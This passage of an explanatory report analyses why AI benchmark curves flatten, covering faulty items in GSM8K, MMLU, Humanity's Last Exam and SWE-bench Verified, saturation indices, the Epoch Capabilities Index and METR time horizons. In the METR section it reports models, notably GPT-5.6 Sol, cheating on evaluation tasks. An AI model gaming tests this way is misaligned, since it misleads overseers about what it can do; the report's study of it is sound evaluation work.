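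The sizes of these effects suggest that most of the gains carry over to new questions similar to those on the test. The worst loss on GSM1k was about 8 points, and the 16 models still solved 70% of the fresh AIME 2024 problems. The MMLU record rose by 42 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If GPT-4 had benefited from practice as much as the newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice would account for about 7 of those points, or a sixth.

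The evidence supports the first reading better when the question is how much more developers were getting out of the same computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after equal practice, the improvement since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size. They tested base models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems. It also leaves out the progress that came from using more computing power.

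Some test-specific gains come late. Format and repeated attempts can raise a score within months, but MMLU was already three years old when the practised models appeared, and models were more familiar with the older AIME problems than with the newer ones. Late gains like these can make the later part of a curve look steeper than it should and hide a slowdown.

### Checking a gain in three steps

An analyst can make three comparisons to see how much of a gain carries over beyond the test, using the same harness and number of attempts throughout.

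1. Compare scores on the public questions with scores on fresh questions of the same kind. To make sure that the fresh ones aren't simply harder, try both sets on people or on models older than the benchmark, or rewrite a little-known test in the same way as a control.
2. Give the older and newer models the same practice, then test them again on the fresh questions. The practice material should not overlap with either set, and it is worth trying more than one collection. Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model. Putting worked examples in the prompt is a weaker substitute.
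3. Compare the gain on tests that developers target with the gain on related tests that they don't. A test that nobody mentions in release announcements is a reasonable candidate, though developers may still use it privately.

In this invented example, a newer model has beaten an older one by 30 points on a public test.

| Comparison | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
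| Public questions | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Fresh questions | 49 | 70 | 21 |
| Fresh questions after equal practice | 64 | 74 | 10 |
| Related tests that nobody targets | 40 | 46 | 6 |

The gain is 9 points smaller on the fresh questions, so 9 of the 30 points were specific to the public ones. Another 11 came from familiarity that the older model could acquire with the same practice, which left the newer model with a 10-point advantage. In log-odds, the three gains are 1.39, 0.89 and 0.47, so the share that remains after each step is about the same as in points. The 6 points in the last row confirm that the newer model is better at something beyond the original task, but subtracting them from the 10 would be meaningless because they come from tests with a different difficulty and slope.

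With 1,000 fresh questions, the 21-point gain has a standard error of about 2 points. With only 100, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the difference between gains of 30 and 21 points could easily be due to chance.

The 21-point gain is the relevant one for a company that is choosing a model for exactly this kind of task and won't train it further. A company that will train its chosen model on its own examples should expect an advantage closer to 10 points.

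## Finding out why a curve has flattened

A frontier curve can flatten for five main reasons, and it helps to check them in the order below, because the earlier ones can look like the later ones. For instance, a question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard question until somebody reads it.

| Possible cause | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The score is near the true ceiling | The items that top models miss turn out to have wrong keys, missing information or unfair grading |
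| The differences are within noise | The gap between top models is no bigger than a rerun or a new set of items could produce |
| The remaining items are much harder | The missed items are sound, and models' success rate on them is low but rising |
| The field has stopped trying | Few recent models have a score, and a current model beats the record when somebody runs it |
| Models have stopped improving at the task | Current models do no better than older ones on sound items that skilled people can solve |

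Several of these can be true of the same curve.

### How auditors find faulty items

The surest way to find a test's ceiling is to read every question, but MMLU has about 14,000 of them in 57 subjects, and many need a specialist. Auditors therefore look for ways to read the most suspicious questions first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of models' right and wrong answers:

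1. Collect the results of many models on every question. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.
2. For each pair of questions, measure whether models that get one right also tend to get the other right.
3. Average each question's correlations with all the others.
4. Give experts the 50 questions with the lowest averages to read.

The method assumes that a model of ability θ answers question j correctly with probability σ(θ − zⱼ), where zⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. A stronger model is more likely to get any question right, so scores on two questions should not be negatively correlated across models. A wrong answer key breaks this pattern because strong models are marked wrong for answering correctly, while weaker ones sometimes gain the mark by giving the key's incorrect answer.

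A sound question can also break the pattern if it needs a skill that the rest of the test doesn't, so experts have to make the final decision. Models resemble one another more than human test takers do, which can hide faults. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, experts confirmed a larger share of flagged questions when the statistics came from more models and a wider range of developers.

Some of the faults were in the grading, not the questions. On one GSM8K problem, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded by HELM, a public leaderboard, they found faults in about 30, of which 28 were grading faults. Grading faults like these lower the ceiling only for models that write their answers in a format the grader rejects, so two models can have different ceilings on the same test.

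### The "42% error rate" on GSM8K

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index warns of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", citing Truong and colleagues for a range from 2% on MMLU's maths questions to 42% on GSM8K. But their study doesn't support either figure as an error rate.

The label on the AI Index chart, "Precision@50", means the share of the 50 flagged questions that experts found to be faulty. The method deliberately picks the worst-looking questions, so this share measures how well the flagging works. It can be very high even on a test with few faulty questions.

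The chart also seems to have the wrong unit. One question out of 50 is 2%, so every percentage should be even, but the bars include 9%, 23% and 31%. These numbers make sense as counts, and the original figure prints the number of faulty questions beside each bar, as Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study also notes. On GSM8K, 42 of the 50 flagged questions were faulty, which is 84%, the highest precision in the paper. Truong explained the 84% correctly in an article published by Stanford HAI itself: "more than eight-in-ten questions flagged for review had demonstrable flaws."

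Checking the scores would also have raised doubts about the claim that two in five GSM8K questions were invalid. The 16 models in the study by Cheng and colleagues averaged 94.9% on the benchmark, which would be very unlikely if the claim were true.

The 42 faulty questions are 4.2% of the test's 997, which is a minimum error rate. Truong and colleagues put the real rate at about 5%, citing an earlier revision of the test, but the labels they took from that revision mark 88 questions (8.8%) as faulty. Their own expert then found 16 more. An average score of 94.9% is still possible, because a model can guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question or may have seen the official answer. Subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% therefore gives only a rough ceiling, which models can sometimes beat.

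The same calculation gives minimum error rates for parts of MMLU:

| Part of MMLU | Questions | Faulty among the 50 flagged | Minimum share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school maths | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 2.4% |
| Professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 2.3% |
| Five other subjects | 565 | 31 | 5.5% |

Together these make up 45 of the 1,349 questions, or 3.3%, and nobody in this study read the other 1,149. Some questions refer to an earlier question that is missing. Others lost the right option when somebody cut the options from five to four. Several clinical questions ask for the "second most common" of something without giving a place or a year.

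These eight subjects may not represent all 57 in MMLU, but Gary Marcus's 2024 guess that the benchmark's practical ceiling might be 95% looks reasonable. GPT-4's 86.4% was well below that, so faulty questions alone probably don't explain the plateau he saw.

### The ceiling of Humanity's Last Exam

Adversarial filtering raises the share of faulty questions in a benchmark. It removes questions that current models get right, but when the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong and the question stays. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and current models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of those and almost none of the 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%.

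Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found similar error rates. The company FutureHouse, using human reviewers and AI tools, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. They also invited the public to report errors and had students from leading US universities solve a sample of the questions in full, then used the results to correct the test.

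The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These counts don't show that three quarters of the exam is faulty, because many repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers couldn't decide.

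We can use the models' results to estimate what share of the questions had faults that affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 29.9 points on text questions where the team had corrected the problem or the answer, and by 7.8 points on the whole text-only test. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected questions make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the test. The same calculation for the six other models in the table gives between 24% and 29%.

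If about a quarter of the questions are faulty, the ceiling on the uncorrected exam is roughly 75% to 80%. It is a little above 75% because models matched the official answer on 8% to 20% of the faulty questions. The ceiling would be lower if many of the uncertain questions were faulty too. Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% in August 2026 was well below that ceiling, but a plateau in the high seventies would be weak evidence of a limit on AI.

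The corrected answers may be biased towards what models tend to say, because models helped to find the faults and suggest repairs. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions and about 24% on the rest, by the same kind of estimate. Bias could cause that difference, but so could the original filter. An easy question with a wrong answer key would have passed the filter, and correcting the key makes it easy again.

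The audit also suggests looking for wrong answer keys first among the questions that a good model gets "wrong" with high confidence. On the faulty questions, models were often confident but marked wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

Missing context and matters of taste can also lower a test's ceiling. Majumdar sees signs of this on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests, and on writing tests. Researchers can check for missing context by adding it and running the test again. If the score jumps, the lack of context was limiting it.

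### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. The changed code must pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the problem is solved, and tests in the second check that nothing else has broken.

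Many of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI produced a cleaner version in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly. In the six months to February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

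To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check things the description never asked for | 26 | 18.8% |
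| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

One task with narrow tests is to fix a tool that draws diagrams of code but ignores certain information about data types. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem but picks another name will fail. In a task with wide tests, the original fix corrected three separate bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

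The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of all 500. Like Precision@50, the 59.4% figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model had trouble with. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks for this study. o3 could solve them consistently, so their tests are possible to pass, but they could still be too lenient and accept bad fixes.

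If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% would be almost there. This changes how the last six months look:

| Assumed ceiling | Share of avoidable errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 0.35 |
| 83.6% | 69% | 1.25 |

With the lower ceiling, the gain in log-odds is more than three times as large. Faulty tasks could then explain most of the apparent slowdown.

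However, some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that such a setting might have been added in about version 4.1 of the software, which evidently came from its training data. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise in the record. Leaked knowledge could therefore have been enough to cause the rise, but this doesn't prove that it did, because older models may have solved some of the same tasks.

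OpenAI then checked whether its own and other companies' models had seen the tasks before. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification code. Because GPT-5 had been given the official fixes, a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. The results are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how many points this added to the models' scores.

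A score of about 80% could reflect both faulty tests, which lower scores, and leaked solutions, which raise them. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. For now, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning revealed fewer and milder leaks.

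Dropping the test was sensible, but the conclusion is broader than the evidence. The engineers found no serious fault in 56 of the difficult tasks, and a model that began to solve those without having seen them would have improved. OpenAI also competes on this leaderboard, although it helped create the test and had little reason to exaggerate the test's faults.

### Differences within the noise

The top models may also be too close together for the test to separate. Akhtar and colleagues proposed an index for this, based on the gap between the best model and the fifth best:

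S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

S is 1 if the two models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, which is the basis for their headline claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

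This result depends heavily on n. Akhtar and colleagues set n to the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand and they didn't want the largest tests to dominate the results.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. The index calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, which is 100. This gives a standard error of 4.0 points, an R of 0.49 and an S of about 0.78, which is highly saturated on the index. With the full 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, R is 4.9 and S is practically zero, so the two scores are easy to tell apart.

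The paper works through five benchmarks. Recalculating them with the full number of questions gives very different values for most:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S as published | S with all questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
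| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Counting all the questions lowers S on every test with a gap, so the number of saturated benchmarks could only fall from 29. In the researchers' check, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change. The finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends on this one setting.

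Akhtar and colleagues reply that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and that most benchmarks that change category move to a neighbouring one. This is a good defence of using the index to compare which kinds of test saturate more, since that comparison depends on the order. But we can't use a stable order to work out how many benchmarks have passed a fixed threshold.

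It arguably makes sense to use less than the full number of questions, because leaderboard scores also contain noise from different prompts and harnesses, which adding questions doesn't remove. But the square root seems too small. For Humanity's Last Exam, which has a gap of 11.4 points on 2,500 questions, it gives an R of 1.23, below the 1.96 that the paper uses for a reliable difference. On MATH-500, R is below 1.96 with either method (0.30 or 1.40), so it is fairly safe to say that the test no longer separates the top five.

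An analyst who has each model's results on individual questions can measure a lead more precisely than either version allows. Suppose model A scores 91% and model B 89% on the same 1,000 questions. The formula above, with all the questions counted, puts the 2-point lead at 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be luck. But if the models differ on only 40 questions, with A alone right on 30 and B alone right on 10, A's lead of 20 questions has a standard error of about √40, or 6.3. The lead is then 3.2 standard errors and probably real.

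The index doesn't take a benchmark's ceiling into account, so it doesn't separate saturation from stagnation. The top models on LiveBench cluster at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks may include other stagnant ones.

### Age and private tests

The same study looked for features associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the difference would be only two or three benchmarks.

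In a statistical model that considered many features together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built in, because the formula for S includes that number. A very small test will look saturated almost regardless of which models take it. With 30 questions and scores of 95% and 90%, for example, S is already 0.91.

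Contrary to their hypothesis, Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private tests would have run from 7% to 93%. In their conference slides, the researchers list private tests under "Myth Busting" and claim that they have "no protective effect", but a sample of four is far too small to support that claim. Private questions still prevent direct leaks of the kind OpenAI found, whether or not they delay saturation.

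### When the remaining items are harder

If the missed items are sound and the test is large enough to separate the top models, the curve may be flat because the remaining items are far harder. Converting the overall score to log-odds can't correct for this. It is better to run each model many times on the hard items and record how often it succeeds.

In the earlier example of a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, suppose every recent model solves the easy ones.

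| Year | Success rate on the hard items (%) | Log-odds on the hard items | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4.6 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 5 | −2.9 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 20 | −1.4 | 84.0 |

The overall score rises by less than 4 points in two years and looks like a plateau. But on the hard items, the models improve by about 1.6 log-odds units each year, and the curve is about to become steep again. If the success rate on these items had stayed at 1% through several generations of models, difficulty alone would not explain the plateau, because better models should succeed more often even on hard items.

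The 56 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks without a serious fault would suit this kind of check if not for the leaks. With so few tasks, an overall success rate near 50% would have a standard error of up to about 7 points, so only large improvements would show up.

### When nobody is trying

A curve also flattens if nobody tries to beat the record. Developers' reports are a good place to check for this. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 of these reports and found 190 different benchmarks, far more than any one developer is likely to run on every new model. They also found that many leaderboards lack recent models.

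Some benchmarks are used far more than others. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives a usage count of 61 for the mathematics test AIME 2025 and 57 for the coding test SWE-bench, but only 3 for SWE-Lancer, another coding test. SWE-Lancer also has one of the index's highest scores for separating models, so a test can be little used and still have something left to measure. A flat record on a test used this rarely is very weak evidence about AI progress.

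The obvious way to check whether a curve is flat for lack of effort is to run a current model on the benchmark. If it beats the old record without special preparation, the curve was flat because nobody had tried. If it doesn't, lack of effort is still possible, since the developers of the record-holding model may have trained it for that test. Giving both models the same practice would help to show whether lack of effort was the cause.

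### When models have stopped improving

The remaining explanation, and often the first one people suggest, is that models have stopped improving at the task. To support it, an analyst needs sound items that skilled people can solve, enough of them to detect a modest gain, and recent models run with a good harness and a reasonable budget. If success rates on the hard items still don't rise from one generation to the next, this explanation is probably right. The case is stronger if scores on other tests of the same skill are also flat.

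On TaxEval, the best model of early 2026 scored only 2.6 points higher than a 2024 version of GPT-4o, though models improved greatly in the meantime on tests that look harder. This may mean that models have barely improved at tax questions. But disputed answers or missing facts about the taxpayer would produce the same curve if they capped scores near 80%. Somebody would have to read the questions that the best models miss to find out which explanation is right.

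Even real stagnation may end abruptly, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, and nothing in the flat part of that curve showed when.

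## Measuring progress after one benchmark flattens

Researchers can still compare the best models after a benchmark saturates by combining many benchmarks into one scale with a wider range, rating tasks by how long they take people, or studying how models solve the items they all get right.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

As Epoch AI explains, a benchmark only separates models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it, so a scale that covers a wide range of ability has to combine tests of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues combine them with a logistic formula, in which a model's score depends on its ability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The formula doesn't use dates, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

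The method depends on models with scores on more than one of the tests. In this invented example, the old and new models have no test in common, but the middle model has scores on both tests.

| Model | Easy test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | – |
| Middle | 88 | 12 |
| New | – | 50 |

Suppose that both tests have a slope of 1, and set the easy test's difficulty at 0, since the scale has to start somewhere.

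1. The old model's 50% has log-odds of 0, so its ability equals the easy test's difficulty, 0.
2. The middle model's 88% has log-odds of about 2, so its ability is 2.
3. On the hard test, the middle model's 12% has log-odds of about −2. The test is therefore 2 units above the model, at a difficulty of 4.
4. The new model's 50% on the hard test puts its ability at 4 as well.

The new model is 4 units ahead of the old one, although they were never scored on the same test. Without the middle model, we could move the hard test and the new model up or down the scale together, and every predicted score would stay the same.

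The answer also depends on the hard test's slope. If the slope is 2, log-odds of −2 mean a gap of only 1 unit, so the hard test and the new model are both at 3. The second step is then half as large as the first, which means progress slowed instead of staying steady.

Giving the old model the hard test would help determine the slope. The formula predicts a score of 1.8% if the slope is 1 and 0.25% if it is 2. On 100 questions, the model would get about two right in the first case and probably none in the second, but a model with a true rate of 1.8% would also get none right about one time in six. Linking the two tests reliably therefore requires many models with middling scores on both.

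Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, including only models with scores on at least four of them. They used a standard least-squares program to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that gave predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values. To anchor the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

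On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the hardest to estimate. Few models score well on them, so most of their data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overstates these benchmarks' difficulty. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit without adding any information.

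### A bend in the trend, and how often the method finds one by mistake

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress. They fitted two straight lines to the abilities of the best models, one before and one after whichever date gave the best fit, which was April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This was just under the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for calling a change an acceleration.

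To test how reliable such a result is, they ran the method on simulated data. When ability growth suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when growth stayed constant, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data.

This is a high rate of false alarms. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one only from 50% to 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

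### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI keeps this kind of scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of Ho and colleagues' units is worth about 24 ECI points. These are some of the records:

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed |
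| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – |

All but the last come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Its newsletter of 11 November reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record within days.

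The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 14-point trend predicted a record of about 168 for mid-November. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend, though still just inside the 90% prediction interval.

An ECI value is easier to interpret as a set of expected scores. In data that Epoch AI published earlier, models rated close to 140 mostly scored between 60% and 80% on OTIS Mock AIME, the school competition problems. Those with FrontierMath results scored about 5% to 10% on that much harder mathematics test. GPT-5, rated about 150, scored around 90% on OTIS Mock AIME and 26% on FrontierMath. These ten ECI points therefore correspond to a gain of roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on either test, although only OTIS Mock AIME was nearly saturated by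 then.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR's time horizon uses a unit that people already understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed at a given rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
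2. It runs the model six times on each task, with tools, and checks the runs for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The curve in step 3 has the form

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

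Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
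| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 about 4 minutes, according to Understanding AI. In METR's current fit, the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's expanded set of tasks, put annual growth at about tenfold, up from threefold before 2024.

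A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

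The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher ECI than Claude Opus 4.6 (156.5 against 155.0) but less than half of Opus 4.6's time horizon. The models' uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures, so neither measure is good evidence of which model is better.

### Where the time horizon stops working

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but this measure can saturate too because the available tasks are limited in length.

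Small differences in success on long tasks have a large effect on the estimated 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.41, so the curve predicts success on 60% of 6-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. A new model with the same β that solved 60% of the 12-hour tasks, ten percentage points more, would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours, twice as long. METR has so few long tasks that it can hardly measure a ten-point difference.

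Analysis choices also matter more near the top. In March 2026, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier models. An error like this changes the slope of the trend as well as its height.

Cheating is a further difficulty. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. R&D World reports how much the result depended on the treatment of those runs:

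| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes most of the evidence on some of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Cheating isn't limited to one model. In a report covering February and March 2026, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

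As of October 2026, METR had not added a model to its time horizon page since May. The page therefore listed no time horizon for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the models people most wanted to compare.

### Reading the solutions to items that models all get right

Writing harder tasks takes time, so a third approach is to get more information from the old ones by comparing transcripts, which record each model's reasoning, messages and use of tools. Two models may get the same score for solving a problem, but their transcripts can show that one solved it directly and the other after several wrong turns.

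*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs and several other institutions, tests whether those differences can predict how models will do on harder items. The researchers simulated saturation with past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. Models from one half-year served as references for predicting the abilities of models from the next.
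2. They treated an item as saturated if the three best reference models had all solved it.
3. They gave each prediction method only the correct solutions to those items, along with the reference models' abilities.
4. They compared its predictions with the new models' abilities on the remaining, harder items.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and judges which came from the more capable model. Its average squared error over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 was 0.26, compared with 0.86 for using simple features such as length, 1.01 for scoring each transcript separately, and 1.37 for the baseline.

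The 5.3 refers to squared errors. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units, so the typical error shrank by a factor of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. Adding the usual half-year of progress to that average would have made the comparison fairer. Still, the other methods were compared with the same weak baseline and did much worse, so the judge probably provided some useful information.

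The gain was clearest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics, the improvement was not statistically significant.

Much of the information was in the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62, and the effect was similar in science and cybersecurity. Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, but in a separate coding test with it hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

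The method failed badly in mathematics in early 2025, when the reference models predated most reasoning models. The error was 0.24 for three new models without reasoning but 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which the judge rated between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. The relationship between how a solution looked and how able the model was had evidently changed.

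A measure of progress should detect that kind of advance. Pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of ten periods over a longer history of mathematics and science results. Transcripts are probably most useful for comparing models of a similar type, with some harder items held back to check that the predictions are still accurate.

### The evidence that progress sped up in 2024

The joined scale and the time horizon both suggest that AI has improved faster since 2024. In an early analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024, at about 15 points a year compared with 8 before, and that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. It warned that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The later figures of 6 and 14 points a year leave those models out and separate reasoning models from the rest, so the size of the speed-up depends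 partly on how one divides the data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, describes a more careful test on four measures:

| Measure | What it combines | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a log scale | Software tasks of different lengths | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
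| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No |

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a harder test than checking which curve fits best in hindsight, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

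On the three measures that sped up, two lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted the scores nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact rate. The result also held when the researchers filled in daily values between releases so that a burst of new models would not look like faster progress.

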